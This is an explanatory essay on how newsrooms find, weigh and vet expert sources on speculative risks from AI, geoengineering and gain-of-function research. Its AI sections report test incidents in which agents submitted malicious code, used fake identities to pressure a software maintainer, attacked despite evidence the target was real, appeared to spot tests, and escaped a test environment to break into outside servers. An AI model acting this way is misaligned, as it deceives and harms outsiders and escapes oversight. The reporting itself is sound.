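# How newsrooms choose and vet expert voices on speculative technology risks

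## What makes a technology risk speculative, and who decides how it is covered

A technology risk is speculative when nobody can estimate its likelihood from a record of past cases. Insurers can price house fires because they have records of how often houses burn. No such record exists for a pandemic that began with a deliberately modified virus, a planet cooled on purpose, or an AI system that people can no longer control. News organisations rely on experts to cover these dangers, but the experts disagree about how large the dangers are and sometimes about whether they exist. Editors and reporters choose which experts the public hears, often on deadline and usually without the training to judge the science themselves. Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper that grew out of his reporting on COVID-19, treats it as a fundamental problem of the trade that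 journalists "often lack the competence to directly assess the validity" of what experts tell them.

### Three contested technologies

Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems that can reason, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The gravest fear about it is existential risk, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. In the usual account, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people cannot correct or stop them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who built the field, take this risk seriously. In 2023, they and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks such scenarios are far-fetched. Other critics object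 mainly to the attention the prediction gets. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen cited the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that stories about extinction divert attention from present problems such as discrimination and AI's use of energy and water.

Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The most-studied proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to send some sunlight back to space. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, warns that a badly planned deployment could shift tropical rainfall, and that if a large deployment stopped abruptly, the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. Hundreds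 of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign against the technology that also opposes public funding for research into it. The scientists and funders on the other side think a hotter world may be worse than one with dimmed sunlight. More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss climate interventions, and Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Both camps believe they are warning of a danger, so it is hard for an editor to present one as alarmed and the other as calm.

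Gain-of-function research covers experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Virologists do this work partly to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. In the best-known examples, made public in 2011 and 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the standard animal stand-in for humans in flu studies. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, fear that a laboratory accident or someone copying a published method could release an altered virus and cause a pandemic. Fouchier and other virologists reply that high-containment laboratories keep the danger very small and that the knowledge helps health agencies prepare. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and a presidential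 order of May 2025 called for another pause.

### Four parts of a risk claim

Sources rarely separate the parts of a risk claim, so the editor's first step is to do it. Most risk claims contain four parts: an observed fact or measurement, a causal mechanism that explains how the technology would bring about the harm, a forecast that attaches a probability to a future event, and a judgement about what people should do. The probability is often only implied by a word like "could". A quotation may go from a laboratory result to a demand for a ban in two sentences, and a reader cannot tell where the measurement stopped.

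A reporter can check a measurement today by asking for the data and for someone independent who has looked at them. A mechanism is a chain of steps, and researchers can usually test some of them now, by experiment, by computer model or by studying something similar in nature. Other steps can't be tested until somebody uses the technology. A forecast can't be checked until its date arrives. A judgement can never be checked by evidence alone, because it depends on how people weigh one kind of loss against another. On the pandemic, Time argues that epidemiologists know far more than other citizens about slowing a virus but have "no exclusive knowledge" of how to weigh personal freedom against illness and death. Evidence still matters to a judgement, since a ban based on a false measurement loses its support.

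### Pinatubo, rainfall and the decision to do research

A source might tell a reporter that putting particles in the stratosphere would cool the planet but disrupt rainfall, that some government will probably do it anyway, and that research should therefore stop.

The observational evidence behind this comes mostly from the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which put roughly 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Average global temperature then fell, and the cooling peaked at 0.3 to 0.5°C by mid-1992, according to the Royal Society. River flow and rainfall over land also declined. Both supporters and opponents of geoengineering can use these measurements.

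The basic mechanism is well supported. Sulphur dioxide turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, the droplets reflect sunlight, and climate models reproduce both the cooling and the weaker water cycle. The models also consistently project lower global average rainfall with the particles than without them, and a larger drop than if the world achieved the same cooling by cutting greenhouse gases. Where the rain would change is much less certain. Few models have simulated this, and their grid squares are often about 100 kilometres wide. Many of the models also make the Asian summer monsoon too weak and stop it too far south, which is a serious flaw because billions of people depend on that rain.

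Pinatubo cannot fill this gap because it was a single pulse that faded within a few years, and after a pulse the land cools much faster than the ocean. A deployment would need continual injections, possibly for many decades, which would make the droplets grow larger, reflect light less efficiently and fall out sooner. A source who cites Pinatubo as proof that the technique is safe, or that it will cause droughts, has gone beyond the evidence.

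Even a real deployment would answer some questions slowly. The summary edition of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* roughly estimates that instruments should detect the particles within days and their effect on the planet's energy budget in about a year. Confidently detecting a change in surface temperature might take decades, and longer for any single region. The claim that "we will know once we try it" is therefore badly misleading for some of these effects.

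The chance that somebody deploys climate-cooling technology has little to do with atmospheric physics. Cost estimates run to a few tens of billions of dollars a year for each degree of cooling. One degree would take about 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, while Heathrow handles about 650 take-offs a day. Readers could see this as cheap or prohibitive, depending on who would pay. Harvard's Salata Institute, in *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), reported a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly approach these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. Both may be right, since deployment by a lone rogue and rivalry between great powers are different events. An editor who asks "deployment by whom, on what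 scale, by when?" will often find that two quoted experts were forecasting different things. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), set out four scenarios for 2036 so that policymakers could stress-test their plans. A headline that presented one as a prediction would add a claim about its likelihood.

Whether to research solar geoengineering is a matter of judgement. The US National Academies, in *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021), favoured a research programme under governance, in coordination with other countries and alongside emissions cuts. The Non-Use campaigners oppose such a programme. The Royal Society's report recommends neither course. NERC (2026), the British funder of environmental science, calls the field "highly contentious" and has put £10.5 million into four projects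 that use computer modelling only. All of them can accept the same Pinatubo data and still disagree over questions such as whether an official programme lends the idea legitimacy and whether it weakens the will to cut emissions. Those questions are partly empirical, so a reporter who presses a source on a judgement will sometimes find that it rests on another forecast, which the source had not stated.

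### A flu virus in ferrets

The gain-of-function argument also divides into an observation and a forecast, and most of the dispute is over the forecast. The observations by Fouchier's team are on record. They introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and passed the virus from ferret to ferret until they had a strain that travelled through the air between cages. The ferrets that caught it through the air did not die, a detail missing from some of the early warnings.

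For a pandemic to start, a worker would have to catch the virus, carry it out of the building, and infect other people, and the virus would have to spread among them as it had among ferrets. Laboratories keep records of accidental infections, so reporters can look into the first step, but no ethical experiment can test whether the virus would spread among people.

In 2014, Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year of setting off a pandemic. Fouchier responded with his own calculation, in which the event would take billions of years to occur. The two results differ by a factor of millions, and a story that simply quoted both would not help readers judge the risk. A reporter can, however, examine why they differ. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident rates across high-containment laboratories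 in general, whereas Fouchier gave credit for the extra precautions in his own. A reporter can find out now whether those precautions work and whether other laboratories use them. How much risk a laboratory may impose on strangers in exchange for knowledge about flu is a judgement that even a perfect accident record would not settle.

### When "unfalsifiable" is the wrong word

People who doubt these dangers often call the claims unfalsifiable. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A claim can meet this standard even if nobody can test it yet. The prediction that a modified flu virus will start a pandemic before 2050 is falsifiable, but a newsroom publishing an article this week can't wait to find out whether it is true.

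If a forecaster gives an event a 10 per cent chance, the outcome alone can't prove the forecaster wrong. Judging the forecaster's accuracy means checking whether, over many forecasts, the events rated at 10 per cent happened about one time in ten. Unprecedented catastrophes don't supply such a record, and nobody would survive extinction to check the forecast, so the headline probability may be impossible to verify for as long as it matters.

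Reporters can usefully ask any source what result would change their mind, and whether somebody could obtain it within a year or two. The question applies equally to reassuring sources, because "this will never happen" is also a forecast. Some sources have no answer. One person may take an AI system's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Another may blame every failure on the artificial conditions of the test. Either view is unfalsifiable if no result could count against it. Researchers showed in 2026 that both suspicions can be tested by measurement.

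### An AI prediction that became an observation

One example is the claim that AI agents will deceive people to finish their assigned tasks, that more capable agents will do so in ways nobody can stop, and that governments should halt development. For years, the deception was part of a proposed mechanism that theorists argued would occur, and critics could fairly answer that it had not.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those were among the 43 runs attempted by its model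 Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and set up fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, which the maintainer refused to do. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and UK AISI described the behaviour as a kind of deception that "until recently, had been largely theoretical".

Testers have now observed the malicious code and the fake identities. Any news story about them should include the test conditions in the same paragraph. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. UK AISI said it could not tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

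One possible explanation for the attack was that Mythos 5 thought it was playing a game, since it had referred to its targets as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study of October. They recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, it more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It mostly stopped only when they also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The "game" explanation therefore cannot fully account for the model's behaviour, although Mythos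 5 did often argue, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

The same team then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four models did so in between 0.3 and 8 per cent, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models scored far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the models had improved or had become better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different weakness, because its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs. A reporter can print how often models showed such suspicions next to the scores.

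These findings leave much of the original claim unsettled. They all come from hacking exercises, and nobody knows how far they apply to other work. It is still a forecast that such behaviour will one day lead to catastrophe, and whether governments should halt development is still a judgement. But a stock background paragraph from 2023 that calls unprompted deception of real outsiders hypothetical is now out of date, and newsrooms tend to keep running such paragraphs until an editor rereads them.

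### Who makes the decisions

On the news desk, which reports events, the reporter makes the first choices about whom to call, what to ask and which quotations to keep. Quotations make it easy to stop checking a claim too soon. Time draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson's observation that journalists use attributed quotes as evidence and so pass the burden of proof to the source. The sentence "She puts the odds at one in ten" can be accurate even if nobody in the newsroom has asked how she reached that figure.

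The desk editor, who runs a subject area such as science or business, assigns the story and decides its length and prominence. This editor often has more say than the reporter over the headline, where a forecast's conditions are most easily dropped. It also matters which desk gets the story. Research cited by Nieman Lab found that Canadian newsrooms treat AI more as business news than as science. Such decisions add up to patterns in coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories by prevalence, well behind societal and legal risks. The ranking counts mentions and doesn't account for how prominently editors displayed them.

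Larger organisations also have a standards editor, who maintains the house rules on sourcing, wording and corrections and settles disputes between desks. This editor would decide, for example, whether a headline can say "will" when the source said "might". Smaller newsrooms leave these decisions to whoever is in charge that day.

Fact-checkers in the strict sense, meaning staff who independently verify an article before publication, work mainly at magazines. Most newspapers and websites rely on the reporter and editors to do this. A checker can examine a measurement thoroughly. For example, the Royal Society briefing gives the cooling from Pinatubo as 0.3 to 0.5°C in one chapter and around 0.3°C in another, so a checker who consulted it would ask the writer to use the range. For a forecast, a checker can confirm that the source made it, ask what it is based on, and make sure the article has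 kept its conditions. For a judgement, a checker can confirm only the attribution and any facts the source cited in support.

The opinion desk publishes arguments, including op-eds, which are written by outside authors. Many American newspapers run it separately from the newsroom; at *The New York Times*, the opinion editor reports to the publisher rather than to the executive editor, who runs the news side. Many British papers put both under one editor. The separation affects how each desk can handle a risk claim. A news reporter must attribute a claim such as "research should stop" to someone, while an op-ed author can assert it directly, subject to whatever checking the opinion editor requires. The same scientist may therefore explain a rainfall model in a news story and call for a ban in an op-ed a few days later, and a reader who follows a link to the op-ed may not notice that it is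 an opinion piece.

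## Where expert sources come from and who gets quoted

A reporter who learns at noon that a laboratory has altered a flu virus, with a story due at five, has no time to survey the field of virology. She calls a few people and quotes those who call back. Whom she calls depends largely on how she got their names.

### How a name reaches a reporter

A reporter's quickest way to find an expert is through her own contact list. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 British technology journalists, one of whom admitted that reporters who find a fluent speaker "stick to them for maybe too long". A new source takes time to cultivate and may say nothing usable, while an old one has already proved quick and clear. Over the years the list fills with people who are easy to reach and speak concisely, and it leaves out researchers who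 want a day to read the paper first. It also overrepresents people with a reason to talk. Kate Devlin of King's College London told the same team that she speaks in public partly to "myth-bust". Others come forward because they are alarmed, but scientists who find the question open and rather dull seldom have either motive.

Reporters next search earlier coverage and call the people other outlets quoted. Some of the journalists in the study skipped the call and reworked quotations from other articles or press releases, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". One interview can then turn up in a dozen stories, and the next reporter who searches will find the same person named in all of them.

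University press offices promote new papers by their own staff. They reliably put reporters in touch with the researcher behind a finding, but have little reason to suggest a scientist elsewhere who thinks it is wrong. They also choose how to present the finding. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff compared 462 British university press releases on health research with the news that followed. About a third of the releases on animal studies overstated what the results meant for people. When a release did so, 86 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 per cent when it did not. A reporter covering animal research, such as flu experiments in ferrets, therefore has good reason to read the paper before the release.

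Science media centres help journalists find experts before deadline. The UK Science Media Centre opened in London in 2002, after press controversies over genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine. When its staff expect a major paper or a scare, they ask researchers for a few sentences each and send the comments to journalists together, often before the embargo lifts. SciLine, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science hosts, started in 2017 and focuses more on introducing reporters to scientists. A reporter sends a question and a deadline, and the staff look for a scientist who can answer. Both services usually find people who have published on the subject, which is an improvement on relying on a reporter's own contacts. But they favour researchers who can judge a paper in an afternoon and who hold a post at a recognised institution. Ethicists, independent critics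 and scientists in poorer countries are harder to reach this way. The British centre has also taken a side in a public debate. In the late 2000s it helped research bodies argue publicly for experiments on human-animal hybrid embryos. Because it sends every newsroom the same comments, readers may see one scientist quoted in several newspapers and mistake the repeated quote for separate opinions.

Company communications staff are the most persistent in offering expert sources to journalists. One journalist told Brennen and colleagues that they received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Companies offer an executive, an early look at the product and a finished quotation, but not employees who disagree with the company. Many university press offices cannot put in as much effort.

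Think tanks and campaign groups keep spokespeople on call and are good at explaining what a government might do, but they put forward people whose positions are settled. A reporter covering geoengineering who calls the Non-Use campaign and then an advocate of research will get a lively debate, but she won't hear from the climate modeller who thinks the answer depends on rainfall results nobody has yet. Reporters who take names from open letters will find the same bias towards people with settled positions.

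### Why a quotation passes for proof

Carlson observed that quotations easily come to serve as evidence. This happens because a reporter who cannot check a technical claim can still check that somebody made it. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman described the same habit in American newspapers in 1972. She observed that quotation marks let reporters show that they had kept their own opinions out, and protected them from blame if the source was wrong.

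In most news, reporters can correct some of their poor choices of source because they find out who was wrong. If a fire chief blames faulty wiring and the inquiry finds arson, the reporter learns to be more careful about relying on that chief. But nobody will learn for decades whether a source was right about deliberately cooling the planet, so poor forecasters stay on the contact list as easily as good ones.

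Being quoted also gives experts authority, just as their titles lend authority to the story. Television producers, conference organisers and other reporters then treat the coverage as a credential, although the first reporter may have called that expert because they were available. Carlson describes authority in journalism as a relationship that reporters, sources and audiences maintain together.

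In February 2020, for example, 27 public health scientists published a short statement in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, condemning the idea that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. The journal's reputation gave the statement weight, and for more than a year many news stories cited it as settled science. Few reporters asked how the signatories had been brought together. Peter Daszak, who helped organise the statement, ran a group that had funded research at a Wuhan laboratory suspected of being the source of the virus.

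### The academics in AI news before ChatGPT

The most detailed count of expert sources on any of the three technologies is by Brennen and colleagues, though it is now dated. They took the 150 most cited academics in each of the UK and the US who listed AI or a related speciality on Google Scholar and had a university email address. One British entry proved unreliable, leaving 149 British academics. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for mentions of each name between September 1980 and September 2019.

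The ten most mentioned people in each country received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the US. More than half the scholars in each country had no mentions, although this group accounted for over half of the academic citations. The ten most cited Americans had a fifth of the US citations but got 3.6 per cent of the mentions. Only 12 people across both countries had more than 30 mentions each. Nine of them had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers.

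Paid work for a company was the characteristic that went most closely with fame.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars employed by a for-profit company | 20 of 149 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Estimated multiple of mentions, other factors held constant | 34.6 | 20.6 |

The last row comes from a negative binomial regression, a method for modelling counts that vary widely. It estimates the multiplier for the expected number of mentions as one factor changes and the others stay fixed. The factors were academic citations, years of research, gender, discipline and industry employment. Citations had no detectable effect.

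If the published standard errors are on the usual logarithmic scale, the large British multiple could plausibly lie anywhere from about 11 to 108, and the American one from about 9 to 48. In a simpler comparison of mentions per person, industry-employed scholars still had roughly eight times as many in Britain and eleven times as many in the US.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Public relations staff may have promoted their companies' researchers to reporters. Companies were also hiring famous professors, so fame may have led to the job. The method could not distinguish between these explanations because Brennen and colleagues recorded each person's employer as of 2019, while the mentions went back to 1980. A professor quoted in 2010 and hired by Google in 2018 counted as an industry voice throughout. Some mentions were also not quotations, and the sample excluded anyone without an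 academic post, such as company engineers and independent critics.

Only 18 of the scholars were women. The ten in Britain received 1.4 per cent of the British mentions, and the eight in the US received 11.4 per cent of the American ones. In the regression, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions in the US, but one or two well-known names could account for that in a group of eight.

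### Counts since then

The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, from the previous year, examined sources of all kinds, not only academics, in eight months of AI reporting by six British outlets. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources and universities 17 per cent, and nearly 60 per cent of the articles were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement. The American figures from after ChatGPT's release are, if anything, more lopsided. Tech Policy Press published a count of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024, in which 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations employed 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned. The count covers only one newspaper over three months, and a paper with a large business desk will quote many businesspeople.

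Most newer research has measured the topics and tone of coverage and has paid less attention to who is speaking. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage in the six months before and after the chatbot's launch in November 2022, using 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites. Software labelled the situation each sentence about AI described, such as a person making a statement or issuing a warning. References to leaders and statements both became more common, which Ryazanov and colleagues interpret as a bigger role for experts, executives and politicians.

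*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analyzed the content of three leading US dailies and found cautious coverage overall, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Some of that may reflect the kind of story, since product launches get positive coverage whoever comments on them. Editors can still ask for a second source from outside the company. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which used a language model to grade stories as positive, negative or neutral about AI, also describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

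An outlet's interests also shape which experts its reporters need. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and colleagues' follow-up to their 27-country study, looked more closely at six of those countries. It found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones most about its social, economic and environmental harms. A desk that starts with misuse will call security specialists, while one that starts with jobs will call economists, and both may fail to notice which experts they leave out.

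These studies sampled different kinds of outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. *Disappointment or hype?* and the Tech Policy Press count drew on elite newspapers. A claim about "the media" based on one group of outlets may not hold for the other.

The evidence on geoengineering coverage is sparser and older. In his 2010 book *Hack the Planet*, the science journalist Eli Kintisch used the term "geoclique" for the handful of scientists who kept appearing at meetings and in articles. Holly Jean Buck's content analysis of early coverage likewise found that a few scientists supplied much of the commentary. Both predate the field's growth, its start-ups and the organised opposition to it, so they are weak evidence about who gets quoted now.

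Comparable counts are even scarcer for gain-of-function research. In 2014, critics of the experiments formed the Cambridge Working Group and defenders responded by forming Scientists for Science. This gave reporters two ready-made lists of names, which did much to determine whom they quoted. Neither side's spokespeople included biosafety officers, who know how often protective gloves tear.

### Too much extinction or too much industry?

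Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", argues that journalists covering AI follow the old rule that "if it bleeds, it leads". She says they push claims about extinction to the front and so give the people making them undeserved importance. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen surveyed the research for Nieman Lab in 2024 and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that coverage mostly follows industry and often takes its claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations".

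The evidence gives Weiss-Blatt some support. Ryazanov and colleagues found language of danger in 37.7 per cent of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8 per cent after. Two people separately read a sample of the danger sentences, and the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent by one reader's count and from 31 to 67.5 per cent by the other's. But much of the rise came from concrete abuses such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats, the category nearest to her complaint, roughly doubled to between 28 and 30.5 per cent. The articles stop on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, so the study excludes nearly all the coverage of it. In the larger count by Allaham and colleagues, which ran into 2024, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories.

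These numbers and the industry complaint can both be true. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement, so researchers will put him under industry if they sort sources by employer and under existential risk if they sort by message. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, holds both views. She has questioned how much attention extinction deserves and has accused news organisations of hyping AI in every boom.

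To measure how far the complaints overlap, a researcher would have to code each quotation for the speaker's employer and for the claim, and note whether it reached the headline and whether anyone answered it. No count can settle whether extinction is over-represented, because that depends on the standard of comparison. Extinction could get too much space relative to the harms people suffer today and too little relative to what would be lost if it happened. Anyone who says extinction gets too much or too little coverage should say which standard they mean.

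The doubters also tend to publish in different places. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, found hardly any scholarly work that makes a systematic case against the concern. The objections appear mostly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media. A reporter who searches journals for a sceptic may wrongly conclude that there are almost none. Searching social media will turn up plenty whose arguments haven't been peer reviewed, but it won't show how many researchers are sceptical either.

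### People who know and may not say

Some of the best-informed people on advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and those companies limit what they can say. Hinton left Google in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* says he left mainly to criticise the company freely, but Hinton said at the time that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and he praised the company's conduct. In both accounts, he felt he had to resign before he could speak freely.

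The following year Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported their demand for better whistleblower protection. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how little detail they gave, which may reflect the confidentiality agreements or may mean they had little to tell.

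The question arose again in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. In July the company had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records. The dismissed staff were Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

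OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers broke company policies, and it alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also shared with reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

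Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they believe they stayed within their jobs. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. The reason OpenAI gave Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to end it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

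Reporters had few ways to test either version. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) noted that none of the three answered its interview requests and that METR declined to comment. Most of what the public read was therefore prepared text from one side or the other, and some of it left questions worth a follow-up call. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. Yet NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which could mean that work was part of it. Other points could be checked against records. IT records would show whether and when Wang asked to lose access. The rules in force at the time would show what Korbak could tell METR, although the letter says the company was still writing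 its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, both sides may sincerely believe they are right.

Korbak and colleagues also say that the dismissals have frightened the people who remain. Frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm this, so a shortage of witnesses proves little either way. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development, so staff were willing to speak at least as a group. A sharp drop in signatures on the next such petition would be indirect evidence of fear, though a change in opinion could also cause the drop.

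The same limits apply to people who think the danger is exaggerated. An employee who thinks a chief executive's talk of extinction is marketing is no freer to say so than a colleague who thinks the safety tests are a sham. Virologists in government laboratories often need a press officer's permission to give any interview. A reporter can ask any insider which subjects are off limits and print the answer beside the quotation. It also helps to print the date a former employee left, because someone who resigned in 2024 has no inside knowledge of a model from 2026.

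### Widening a source list

A reporter can do most of this in an hour, and some of it before there is a story.

1. Before ringing anyone familiar, open the paper or report behind the story and take two names from work that it cites or that disputes it. If the dissent is mainly on blogs, look there too and read the argument before calling.
2. Ask every source who knows the subject well and disagrees with them. People usually know, and the answer is often someone no press office would have suggested.
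3. Look for the missing kind of knowledge. For a flu experiment that may be a biosafety officer. For geoengineering it may be a monsoon specialist in India or West Africa. The Degrees Initiative, a charity that funds research on sunlight reflection in developing countries, publishes the names of its teams.
4. Write beside each name how it arrived. If every name came through companies, or every one through campaigners, make one more call.
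5. Ring slow and careful people on quiet days, so that they will pick up on busy ones.
6. Every few months, count who appeared in the desk's stories by employer, country, gender and number of appearances. One British outlet told Brennen and colleagues that it already tracked the gender of its sources, because "you always end up going back to certain people".

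## Checking that a source is an expert on the claim being made

A wider search turns up sources the newsroom doesn't know, and somebody has to check them before the story runs. It makes sense to start with the quickest check, confirming that the person exists, which a reporter can usually do in ten minutes. The reporter can then look at the person's past work to see which part of the claim they are qualified to discuss, and ask other people how reliable they are. A forecasting record comes last, because few sources have one and it is easy to read too much into it.

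### Does the person exist?

Reporters used to take a source's expertise for granted. *Named* (Waugh, 2026), published by Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, listed more than 50 apparently non-existent experts whom newspapers, magazines and websites had featured more than 1,000 times. "Barbara Santini", supposedly a psychiatrist, spoke for an online sex toy shop and appeared in the British media dozens of times. Three related companies, including the trade-finder MyJobQuote, had supplied more than 20 others, who commented on subjects from interior design to gardening. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) added another three widely published names in July, and *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) described one more in September.

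People usually invent experts to improve a website's search ranking. A link from a newspaper moves a shop's website up the results, so some marketing agencies send reporters quotations from invented people, often with AI-generated portraits. These cases come from lifestyle and consumer coverage. Someone who faked a source on flu laboratories would more likely want influence than web traffic, but could use the same methods.

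Investigators identified the fake experts by looking for the traces that working experts leave. The people from MyJobQuote and its sister companies had no LinkedIn profiles or social media accounts, and customers had no way to book them. For *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press*, NeoMam searched by hand in three places: the company the expert represented, trade and review sites, and social media. It counted people as untraceable if they appeared in none of these, or if what it found showed no evidence of the expertise they claimed. The second condition matters because anyone can make a profile page.

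Services that pass reporters' requests to would-be sources have the same problem. One of them, Pressflow, told Waugh that it had rejected 25 of 37 applicants in a single surge. One doubtful applicant was a nutritionist with no employment history, whose portrait showed her behind what looked like a three-foot banana. Detection software rated the picture 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, so a high score doesn't prove that a source is fake, but it is a reason to ring the person's employer.

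Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* reports that News UK, Reach and Yahoo News responded by removing stories from their archives, and that publishers are reviewing how they use request services. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, announced a checking tool called Made by Humans, so Press Gazette now has a product to promote while it reports on the scandal.

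Fake authors have fooled editors too. Mumbrella's *The case of Margaux Blanchard* reports that at least six publications ran AI-generated articles by a freelancer who did not exist, about people nobody could trace. Wired discovered the deception when the name on the invoice did not match the byline. The Mississippi Free Press later caught another fake author the same way, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026). Accounts departments check the names of people they pay, but quoted sources are not paid, so reporters need an equivalent way to check who they are.

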